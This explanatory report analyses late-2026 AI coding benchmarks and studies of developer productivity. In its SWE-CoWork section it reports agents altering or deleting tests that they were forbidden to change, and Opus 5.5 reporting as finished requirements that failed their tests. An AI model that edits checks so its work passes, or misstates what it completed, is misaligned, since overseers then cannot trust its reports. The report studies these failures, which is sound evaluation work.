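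Other tests from that autumn fit less well. *GDPx*, published on 1 November by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, ranked both models. But it spans eleven fields, including law and biology, so few people would call it a test of coding tools. Specific Labs' Real-SWE included GPT-6 Astra but not Opus 5.5. Snorkel AI's leaderboard ranks both models and remains a possible alternative.

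### Larger tasks and stricter grading

Cognition kept the basic method of the first FrontierCode but took tasks from 55% more repositories, or about 56 if the increase is measured from the original 36. The tasks also cover more kinds of work, such as patching security flaws and speeding up programs.

The average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and the codebases are 25% larger. The number of lines changed per file therefore grew by only about 13%. Most of the extra work is finding more places to change and keeping those changes consistent.

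The new tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria, equivalent to an increase from seven to ten. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all seven 70% of the time and all ten 60% of the time.

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project used, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition attributes the corrections to closer checking by people and AI agents, who often found unusual cases that the projects' code handled wrongly. In one audit, an agent found a security hole in a project's code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

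That case is a good reason to grade more strictly than maintainers do in practice, since the project had been using insecure code. But it also means that some changes good enough for a real project would score zero on FrontierCode 2.0. The 80% figure doesn't measure how many would, because a reference solution may differ from the original for harmless reasons, such as combining several pull requests.

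### Requirements the agent has to work out

Cognition calls the main addition to the grading "thoroughness". A thoroughness criterion covers something a correct solution must do that the request doesn't mention, but that an agent could be expected to infer from the request and the existing code. Cognition's first example is a request that reports a bug in one code path when a sibling path has the same bug.

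In the lending-library example, the user reports only that the borrower export splits names like "Ortiz, Ana". One agent fixes that export and stops. Another goes on to search the repository for other code that writes comma-separated files, and fixes the same fault in the loans export. If fixing the loans export is a blocking criterion, the first agent scores zero even though it did everything the user asked.

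This matters to employers because people who report bugs describe what they saw and usually can't say where else the fault occurs. A partial security patch can be nearly useless, since an attacker who finds one path closed can try the other.

OpenAI had counted hidden tests for undescribed behaviour as a defect in SWE-bench Verified. Cognition responds that an agent must be able to infer any behaviour that is tested but not described. An agent could find the fault in the loans export by searching the code, but it could not infer the function name `get_annotation`. The SymPy task is harder to classify because its tests covered two extra bugs that were different from the one in the request, though a very careful engineer might have noticed them.

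Someone therefore has to judge how much a reasonable engineer would infer. One way to check that judgement is to give the request and the repository to an engineer who has not seen the rubric. Scale AI did this for the instructions it rewrote in SWE-bench Pro V2. A criterion that competent engineers regularly miss is probably unfair to agents too.

Thoroughness can also conflict with FrontierCode's limits on how much an agent may change. Some maintainers want each pull request to fix one thing and would rather receive a note about a second bug. By that standard, an agent that told the user about the fault in the loans export but didn't fix it would have shown good judgement, yet it would fail a criterion based only on the code.

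### A task with its requirements written out

For contrast, Cognition quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how agents work through a computer's command line. The agent must build a much faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. That part checks whether two networks have the same structure, meaning that relabelling the points of one would turn it into the other.

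The request lists the features the agent can leave out and the cases the replacement must handle, including directed and undirected networks, points with no connections, and empty networks. It also notes that Python treats the number 1 and the value `True` as equal, so the new code must do the same. To pass the grading it describes, the code must give the same answers as NetworkX 3.4.2 and be at least 5,000 times as fast on average on random networks of 300 points. If NetworkX took 10 seconds on a pair of networks, the replacement would have to finish in about 2 milliseconds.

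The quoted passage sets exact goals, so the agent doesn't have to guess what the user wants. It can also compare its answers with NetworkX's and time its own code, much as an agent on MirrorCode can check its work against the original program. But the passage gives no hint of how to make the code 5,000 times faster, which is the hard part. Cognition therefore somewhat overstates the contrast when it says that the task specifies the approach and style completely and leaves nothing to infer.

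The two benchmarks therefore test different abilities. An agent might be very good at speeding up an algorithm but still repair only one of two broken exports.

### How far the scores spread

Cognition published scores on both versions for eight models, each at its best reasoning effort. The version 1.1 scores are for the Main set.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
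|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from about 11 points to 28. Half of the new gap lies between GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, which are 14 points apart. The six models from Grok 4.7 down span 11 points, about as much as all eight did on version 1.1. Opus 5.5 kept 83% of its old score and GPT-6 Astra kept 80%, while Kimi K3 kept only 40%. Cognition's own SWE-2 lost more than half of its score.

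More blocking criteria of the same kind would not have produced this pattern. As a rough estimate, if each old score is the chance of meeting every blocking criterion, and the criteria are independent and equally hard, then adding 43% more raises that chance to the power 1.43. Opus 5.5 would then score 42% and Kimi K3 31%, leaving a gap of about 11 points. Opus 5.5 actually scored slightly higher than this estimate, and Kimi K3 scored far lower.

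The new version must therefore test something that the two leading models do much better than the rest, such as being thorough or keeping a larger change consistent across many files. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since a set with more tasks of medium difficulty would separate strong models better than Main did. Total scores can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing each model's score with and without the thoroughness criteria would help.

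The harnesses may also account for some of the 14-point step. If Cognition again used different harnesses for different models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra probably benefited from their own companies' harnesses, while some of the others worked in a plainer one. Longer tasks could increase that advantage, because the harness has more work to keep track of.

The wide spread of scores is weak evidence that the grading was fair. A requirement that no agent could infer would fail strong and weak models alike, which would push their scores together, as grading errors did on SWE-bench Pro. Some tasks could still be unfair without this showing in the scores, because all eight are below 50%.

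### Whether Opus 5.5 really leads

Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.7 points. The significance of that lead depends on the number of tasks and on how often the two models succeed on the same ones. Realistically, a small lead is easiest to detect when exactly the same tasks are hard for both models, because then only random variation between runs can obscure the difference.

If Cognition again ran each task five times, and the tasks vary in difficulty as in Miller's example, the standard error of the gap is 2.6 points for 100 tasks and 2.1 points for 150, the sizes of the two sets in version 1.1. A lead of 2.7 points is then only 1.0 to 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Making such a lead significant at the 95% level would take about 350 tasks. At more than 40 hours of a developer's time each, they would have needed at least 14,000 hours.

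Opus 5.5 also led on version 1.1, by 1.3 points. Two small leads are slightly better evidence than one, though less so if the versions share tasks. Cognition also reports only the result from each model's best reasoning effort, which adds uncertainty.

The evidence for the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the next model down is much stronger. Under the same assumptions about runs and difficulty, that gap of 14.2 points would just exceed chance even if the benchmark had only 50 tasks and no one compared the models task by task. FrontierCode 2.0 is therefore good evidence that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in the harnesses Cognition used, were well ahead of the other six models, but weak evidence about which of the two was better.

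A buyer might reasonably choose between those two on price. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price of Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a 20% price reduction for GPT-6 Astra's successor, which implies that Astra cost $10 and $50. But the cost of a finished job also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Cognition plots score against average cost per run and places Opus 5.5 at the expensive end of the best-value models, those for which no rival both scores higher and costs less. It highlights GPT-6.1 Sol as especially strong for its cost.

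### What other rankings say about the top two

Independent comparisons from the period when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra do not show it clearly ahead, although OpenAI called it "the best model for software engineering to date". On 9 September, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code each scored 62 points on the Coding Agent Index, which combines several tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, scored 60.

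Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a general index and calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. GPT-6 Astra still led the general index, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics.

These rankings support Cognition's order only indirectly, because neither includes Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks, and Fable 5.1 was level with or ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 is therefore plausibly slightly better at software than GPT-6 Astra. But these two results come from different tests, and a small error in either could reverse the conclusion. Epoch AI also lists Cognition's FrontierCode scores, so if its software index uses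 them, its ranking is not fully independent of Cognition's.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a different winner in software engineering, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly first. Opus 5.5 had the best overall score at the launch, although it was only 12%. The software engineering result doesn't directly contradict FrontierCode 2.0, because the Gemini model in Cognition's table is Gemini 4 Argon.

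The result is also fragile. GDPx has 206 tasks in eleven fields, or about 19 per field if divided evenly. A score near 12% on 19 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so a narrow win in one field could easily be chance. Kan and colleagues were pleased that the overall ranking matched their own impression of the models, but this is weak confirmation because they built the test and might have questioned a ranking that surprised them.

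GDPx raises a problem that could affect FrontierCode's new security tasks. Some companies run safety classifiers, programs that block requests they classify as dangerous. Kan and colleagues say that these lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, mostly through tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI behave as intended). A request to repair a security hole is less likely to be blocked than a request to exploit one, but the two can look alike. If classifiers did interfere on FrontierCode 2.0, they would have lowered the scores of the two leading models, whose real lead over the others would be larger than the table shows.

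### The models that followed within weeks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 three days before local news sites carried Toptal's report, so Opus 5.5 was no longer its newest model by then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable 5.2 had already helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. Cognition's October table predates both models, so it can't show which company now leads.

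In general rankings, both new models are ahead of the pair in Toptal's summary. Artificial Analysis places Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index, which covers much more than coding. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and passed Opus 5.5, which has 59. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two new models also lead Epoch AI's general index.

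GDPx shows why such a ranking is a poor substitute for a coding score. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report overall scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The article's subtitle calls GPT-6.2 Astra "bad at SWE" (software engineering). A company that chose a coding tool by overall score would therefore pick a model that the benchmark's makers consider weak at coding.

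Benchmarks also become outdated quickly at this pace. GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in early September, and by late November Kan and colleagues were calling that benchmark saturated. FrontierCode 2.0 had more room for improvement, with a top score of 45.5% in October, but the first version of FrontierCode had to be replaced after less than five months.

### What one average leaves out

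The eight scores show how well each model did overall but not where it failed, although Toptal's headline billed the test as one of each model's limits. For example, half of a benchmark's tasks might be ordinary bugs and features, a quarter security patches and a quarter performance work. A model that scored 60%, 10% and 50% on these would score 45% overall, and so would one that scored 40%, 50% and 50%. The two would rank equally, even though the first would be a poor choice for security patches.

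Real models do differ in this way. In the Coding Agent Index, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 7 points overall. It led by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by 8 on a test of answering questions about code, but trailed by 4 on DeepSWE, in which agents add features to existing projects. On GDPx, Opus 5.5 was best at chip design, while GPT-6 Astra was clearly best at tasks about improving AI itself. Kan and colleagues also found that models from one family sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses, so switching to a newer model from the same company may not fix a particular weakness.

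Toptal's question was about reliability, which differs from average success. Opus 5.5 could get the same 45.5% score with very different reliability. If it solved the same 45.5% of tasks in every run and failed all the others, users could learn which jobs to trust it with. If it had a 45.5% chance of solving each task, it would succeed in all five of five runs only 2% of the time, and users would have to check everything.

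Cognition chose hard tasks and grades them strictly. A programmer who uses Opus 5.5 for small, familiar changes should therefore expect it to succeed much more often than 45.5% of the time.

Toptal supplies freelance engineers, so it benefits commercially if employers conclude from these numbers that AI tools still need expert supervision. That interest could have influenced which findings it emphasised, but not the scores if they are Cognition's. Cognition sells a coding agent and has different reasons to want a hard test. An employer choosing between a tool and one of Toptal's engineers would also need to know how such engineers score on the same tasks. They would probably score below 100%, given how often Cognition found mistakes in the projects' own code.

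## Tests that require every part of a job to be right, October to December 2026

An agent that repairs only one of two broken exports can score zero under FrontierCode 2.0's thoroughness criteria. Several other tests from late 2026 also give no credit for partly finished work. The best agent on one of them completed 8 of 101 assignments, and the best agent on another beat published researchers' code in 28 of 48 tasks.

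### Payment code that is mostly right

The payments company Stripe released *Stripe evals* (Prasad, Mak and Kurse, 2026) on 19 November. It covers 69 scenarios in which an agent must connect a business to Stripe's service: 24 for one-time payments, 26 for subscriptions and 19 for marketplaces that split a customer's payment among sellers. A role-playing model drives each scenario, and the requests are well specified. Stripe ran 14 pairs of model and harness twice on each scenario, with and without a plugin that gives the agent Stripe's own guidance.

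The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs met every criterion that Stripe considers necessary. Simple arithmetic shows how both figures can hold. If a job has five independent checks and an agent passes each one 78.1% of the time, it passes all five in

0.781⁵ ≈ 0.29, or 29% of runs.

For example, a subscription service might need to charge the right amount, deal with a declined card, stop billing after a cancellation, adjust the price when a team adds a member, and respond to Stripe's notifications. An agent that gets everything right except cancellations would get 80% of the marks, but the business would keep charging people who have left.

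By the same arithmetic, a small increase in the score can produce a larger increase in the share of fully correct runs. Both of Stripe's headline figures combine runs with and without the plugin. Averaged over the 14 pairs, the plugin raised the score from 75.8% to 80.6% and the share of fully correct runs from 25.3% to 33.4%. Five independent checks, each passed at those average scores, would give fully correct shares of 25.0% and 34.0%.

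Despite this close fit, a typical scenario may have more or fewer than five checks, because real checks are not independent. An agent that misunderstands how Stripe sends notifications may mishandle declined cards, cancellations and refunds in the same run. When failures cluster like this, more of the other runs are fully correct, so each scenario could have many more than five checks. Scenarios could also have fewer. If agents always passed two checks and passed a third 30% of the time, the average would be 77% and the share of fully correct runs 30%. Agents would then need to fix only one weakness, whereas with five independent checks they would have to improve on all five.

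Prasad and colleagues found that agents use outdated parts of Stripe's interface. In the agents' calls to Stripe, 7% of the parameters were out of date without the plugin, compared with 1.3% with it. In one scenario GPT-6.1 Sol used a parameter that Stripe had only recently removed. A model can't learn about such a change from training data that predates it, so up-to-date documentation is an obvious remedy.

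The strict rule also changes the ranking of some models. With the plugin, Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher average than Claude Fable 5.2 (86.2% against 85.2%), but Fable 5.2 had more fully correct runs (43.2% against 36.0%). With only 69 scenarios, the gap in fully correct runs could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra did best on both measures, with an average of 90.0% and 52.9% of runs fully correct. GPT-6.1 Sol came close on fully correct runs, at 50.7%, and cost $0.61 per run against Astra's $3.63.

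Stripe wrote both the criteria and the plugin, so the plugin may help partly by giving agents Stripe's preferences. Stripe wants businesses to use its current interface, but some code that breaks this rule might still take payments correctly. Stripe has published the benchmark, so others can check how often a strict failure would have cost a business money.

Stripe had built a smaller test earlier. Liang and Ho wrote in *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* that the reason for it was that nobody had measured the gap between solving well-defined coding problems and managing a whole software project. According to InfoQ (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on that test's four full-stack tasks, and a Stripe engineer said that the main limitation was validation rather than writing code. The newer Opus 5.5 averages 83.5% without the plugin on the new test's 69 scenarios. Opus 5.5 is very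 unlikely to be worse at payments than Opus 4.5, so the new test is almost certainly harder or stricter.

### A new employee in a simulated company

In *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), published on 15 November, an agent first has to find out what to build, whereas Stripe's agents get a well-specified request. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real repository, and covers 11 programming languages. The agent joins a simulated engineering company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of the relevant information. It must collect the requirements, settle contradictions between them and write the code, which private tests then grade.

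*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the benchmark, describes the design in more detail. The agent starts with a handover text of a little over 200 words and has eight hours. It can consult a project board, documents in several versions, old chats and earlier proposed changes. On average, six colleagues hold requirements that it needs. At the end it writes a note on what it did. The average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, compared with 107 lines in four files on the original SWE-bench Pro.

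In an assignment of this kind based on the lending-library program, the handover text might ask the agent to add reminders for late books. One colleague knows that reminders start after three days, another knows that schools never get them, and an old document gives the wrong number of days. An agent that asks nobody can write good code that still sends reminders to every school.

Lei and colleagues tested eleven models. Cornelißen gives these results for the best three:

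| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. The order of the top two is not meaningful, since they differ by one assignment and Opus 5.5 passed slightly more tests. Both are far ahead of the rest, as they were on FrontierCode 2.0.

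### Where the work went missing

Lei et al. traced the requirements through the runs of Opus 5.5. When the model asked about an item on the project board, it put its first question to the responsible colleague 93% of the time on average. That figure excludes the items it never asked about. Overall, it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held.

The agent missed some information because it did not follow up after being told to wait. Cornelißen reports that colleagues told it to wait 450 times, and that in 153 of those cases (34%) it never asked again. A weaker model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, sent no messages on average and learned about 2% of what its colleagues knew.

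Opus 5.5 also failed to implement some requirements correctly even when it had the information it needed. These failures accounted for 56% of the failed tests that Lei and colleagues could link to a requirement. In 49 runs, the agent stopped on its own before finishing the assignment, which may also have happened sometimes on ProgramBench.

In its handover notes, Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. Cornelißen adds that agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests.

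### What complete requirements changed

Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start. Neither completed a larger share of assignments, although both passed about 16 percentage points more of the fail-to-pass tests, which took GPT-6 Astra to almost 79%. This suggests that missing information was not the main reason agents failed to finish.

This result is surprising if the checks are independent. GPT-6 Astra's original figures, 62.9% of tests passed and 8% of assignments completed, match what five or six independent checks per assignment would give. With the same number of checks, a rise to 79% of tests should have increased completed assignments from 8 to more than 25. In a sample of 101 assignments, chance could hide an improvement of a few, but it is unlikely to hide one that large.

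The extra passes must therefore have come mostly in assignments where something else was still wrong. Perhaps nearly every assignment contains at least one part too hard for the model, however clear the description. That is plausible when the model has almost 3,000 lines to write.

Faulty tests could produce the same pattern. A complete specification won't help if a hidden test depends on a detail missing from it, as some tests on SWE-bench Pro did. SWE-CoWork's assignments are far larger, so there are more details to miss. Its code and data are public, so outsiders can look for these faults, as Kim did with DeepSWE.

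The 8% also doesn't measure agents against human staff. Few engineers could join an unfamiliar project, question six colleagues and write 3,000 correct lines in eight hours. A person who had done 63% of the work by the evening would carry on the next day. An agent might do the same if someone told it what was still missing, but this benchmark doesn't give it that chance.

### Whether simulated colleagues resemble real ones

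According to Cornelißen, one language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all 26 colleagues, and Lei et al. did not study whether real colleagues would answer differently. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that the researchers similarly caution that a simulated company is not a live one. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agents' behaviour, and the researchers call the links they found between behaviour and results exploratory.

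*TheAgentCompany* (2024) had already put agents in an imaginary software startup where language models played the other employees. In such a test, the instructions to the simulated people partly determine how hard it is for the agent to get information. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a coding benchmark with a simulated user, includes a script for a "busy colleague". If the agent asks several unrelated questions in one message, the colleague must answer only one or push back, and must never mention which topics it is holding back. An agent that sensibly puts five questions into one message would learn less than one that sends them separately.

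Some real colleagues are like that. Others would answer all five questions, add a sixth point that the agent had not thought of, or notice the mistake about schools in its first draft. Real people also forget things, contradict themselves and are sometimes away. It is therefore hard to say whether the job is easier or harder in the simulation than in a real company.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of script matters. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) gave simulated users different personalities and found that agents broke working code more often when the users' requirements were open-ended or kept changing. The result is preliminary and comes from 11 tasks. *UserSWE* (2026), another benchmark of this type, cites a study whose title describes simulated users as "unreliable proxies for human users".

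This objection applies mainly to the figures on communication. More helpful colleagues might have raised the share of requirements obtained above 64%, and colleagues who never asked the agent to wait would have eliminated the 153 forgotten questions. But GPT-6 Astra completed no more assignments when it had every requirement in advance and didn't need to ask anyone, so the low completion rate can't depend much on how realistic the colleagues are.

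Simulated colleagues and strict grading don't always lead to low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), published on 2 December, tests office work rather than programming. It simulates 56 nine-hour working days in companies with 15 colleagues and nine business systems. An agent succeeds on a day only if it fulfils every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon on 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Fable 5.2 is newer than both leaders on SWE-CoWork, so part of the difference in scores may come from progress in models. But office duties also differ from a 3,000-line change, and the two results don't show how Fable 5.2 would do on such a change.

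### Beating researchers at their own code

Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply an equally strict rule to much more specialised work in *FrontierCS 2*. For 47 of the 48 tasks, they took published computer science papers and their code, and deleted the part that was each paper's main contribution. The agent has to write a replacement. The other task is an original code-breaking challenge. The fields include databases, cryptography, robotics and chip design.

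The agent works for five hours in the paper's repository and may change only certain files. It can't reach the internet, so it can't download the deleted code. A separate judge program runs each version the agent submits and returns a score. At the end the agent chooses one version, and the judge tests it on cases the agent has not seen. The run passes only if this version meets the threshold on every metric in every case.

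One task concerns a method for generating video faster by calculating some parts exactly and estimating the rest. To pass, the agent's code must run in at most 96% of the time the researchers' code takes, and three measures of image quality must stay very close to the original's. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip and more accurate on average, but it failed because two clips missed the image-quality limits. No other agent passed either.

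Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, the best result of the 12 agents in the paper. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Opus 5.5 passed 28 of 48 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. With one run per task, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, so the six-task lead could be due to chance. On 16 of the tasks, no agent passed a run.

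Faisal's counts for other models are harder to reconcile with the paper. They come from a longer leaderboard of 20 models, on which Gemini 4 Argon has 26 passes. Mang and colleagues also tested that model, but they report that every agent except Opus 5.5 passed fewer than half of its runs. New runs might explain the difference. In the paper's evaluation, the provider refused two of Gemini 4 Argon's runs, which counted as failures.

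A pass is impressive, but it doesn't show that the agent is a better computer scientist than the researchers who wrote the paper. They had to think of the method and show that it worked, while the agent gets a working system with part of the code deleted and a target to beat. The agent may also remember the paper from training, though a perfect copy of the deleted code would not be 4% faster than the original.

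"Every metric" also covers only what the judge measures, and some thresholds allow a result slightly worse than the original. In one task, agents had to design a circuit that selects which packet of data a network sends next. Opus 5.5's circuit passed on speed and delay, but it was the largest of the three passing designs and can't handle queues as large as the original was built for. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that benchmarks report such drawbacks alongside the pass.

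Some of the solutions contain real ideas. One task is to look up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it was. Muse Wonder 1.0's solution replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, a technique that disk arrays use to recover lost data. Faisal says this made each lookup 27% smaller. Faisal describes the agents as rebuilding known contributions rather than inventing new ones, but that seems too dismissive in this case.

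### Why the same models fail ordinary assignments

The number of separate requirements in each task explains part of the contrast. Mang and colleagues grouped metrics that passed or failed together in every run of a task, which left 115 groups for 48 tasks, or about 2.4 per task. An agent with an independent 80% chance of passing each group would pass about 59% of such tasks. With the same chance of meeting each of eleven requirements, it would complete only 9% of jobs. An agent can therefore do each part of the work equally well on two benchmarks and get very different scores.

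Results within a run of FrontierCS 2 also go together strongly, which helps further. In the statistical model that Mang and colleagues fitted, the chance of passing a group of metrics is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ + u − β)),

where θ is the agent's strength, β is the difficulty of the group, and u is how well this particular run happens to go. The value of u is the same for all groups in a run and has a standard deviation of about 2. For a group that the agent passes half the time, a run one standard deviation better than usual passes with a probability of 88%, and one that much worse passes with a probability of 12%. Five such groups would all pass in only 3% of runs if they were independent. With the shared u, they all pass in about 20%. A good design may improve several measurements of the same program at once, whereas a correct rule about late books does nothing for the rule about schools.

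Feedback probably matters too, as it did on MirrorCode. In many FrontierCS 2 tasks, an agent can submit up to 100 versions, and after each one it learns how many practice cases met each threshold. SWE-CoWork's grading tests are private, which may be why 31% of the items Opus 5.5 called finished were not.

The scope of the work also differs. FrontierCS 2 confines the agent to the few files that held the deleted code, while the average SWE-CoWork solution touches 60 files. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026), published on 1 November, tests one difficulty of larger jobs, which is coordinating changes across repositories. Each of its 171 tasks needs matching changes in more than one repository, and the benchmark checks that changing only some of them is not enough. The best of five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.5%. The most common failure, at 44.2%, was inconsistency between the repositories, for example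 when one program sends data in a new format and another still uses the old one. The 58.5% score is far above 8%, so coordinated changes alone don't make a job nearly impossible for these models.

Employers can provide more of the feedback that FrontierCS 2 gives, though they can't change how many requirements a job has. Cornelißen advises teams to write requirements out fully and to use tests to check an agent's report that everything is done. The experiment with complete requirements suggests that writing them out alone will produce better partial work but few additional finished jobs. Tests that the agent can run while it works may help more. But someone has to know the requirements well enough to write those tests, and for many ordinary assignments that is a large part of the work.

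## How AI coding tools have performed in real work, 2025 and 2026

Benchmark scores leave out the time people spend describing a task, checking the result and repairing mistakes. Depending on how long that takes, a tool that solves half its tasks may save or waste hours. In early 2025 METR measured the net effect and found that experienced developers took longer when they could use AI. Later evidence suggests that the tools now save time, but is weak on how much.

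### The trial that found a slowdown

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed, when they could use any AI tool or none, and 110 with AI forbidden. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

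The trial measured the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1.

The estimate was +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%). It adjusts for the forecasts because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. The times also include changes made after a colleague's review, so developers gained nothing by submitting careless code quickly.

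The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, with those in economics predicting a 39% cut and those in machine learning predicting 38%.

Fixing the list of tasks in advance mattered because developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. A study that counted lines would have reported a large gain from the same work.

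Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues thought the developers' expertise was another cause, since people who know a project that well have less to gain from help. They warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code or small new projects, where AI might save a lot of time.

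### How a working solution can cost time

Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that agents working alone could often write the core of a change in these projects but left out documentation and tests. In August 2025, METR (2025) estimated that changes that had passed all the human-written tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of fixing, about a third of the 78 minutes that the original maintainers had spent on the whole job. METR called these estimates very rough.

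A simple model shows how this affects a developer. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to instruct the agent and read its work. If the agent succeeds, which happens with probability p, the developer spends 26 minutes finishing the change. If it fails, the developer does the whole 78-minute job by hand. The average time is then

15 + 26p + 78(1 − p) = 93 − 52p minutes.

The agent saves time only if it succeeds more than 29% of the time. A 50% success rate cuts the developer's time by 14%, and a 90% rate cuts it by 41%. If instructing the agent and reading its output takes 30 minutes instead of 15, an agent that succeeds half the time makes the developer slower. A benchmark measures only the success rate, and the other numbers depend on the person and the project.

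### Why the follow-up trial broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

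METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

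Holding back tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a developer's tasks and saves 4% on the rest. If the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 19%, but a trial that excludes the first group will measure 4%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, puts the speedup at 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% for the whole sample.

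The 19% slowdown is now out of date. METR believes that AI's effect on developers' speed had improved by early 2026 compared with its first trial, and it published the follow-up months before Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra came out. The developers' refusal to give up AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers in the first trial also thought, wrongly, that the tools were helping.

### What technical workers report

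METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers, between February and April 2026. It asked them about the value of their work as well as its speed. The two can differ because AI makes some low-value jobs quick to do. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one.

The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. Both results could be right because the two groups did different kinds of work, but the trial is a good reason to distrust estimates made from memory.

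METR found other signs of exaggeration. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. The survey is decent evidence that technical workers feel much more productive than they did a year earlier, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of the gain.

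### OpenAI's figures on its own research

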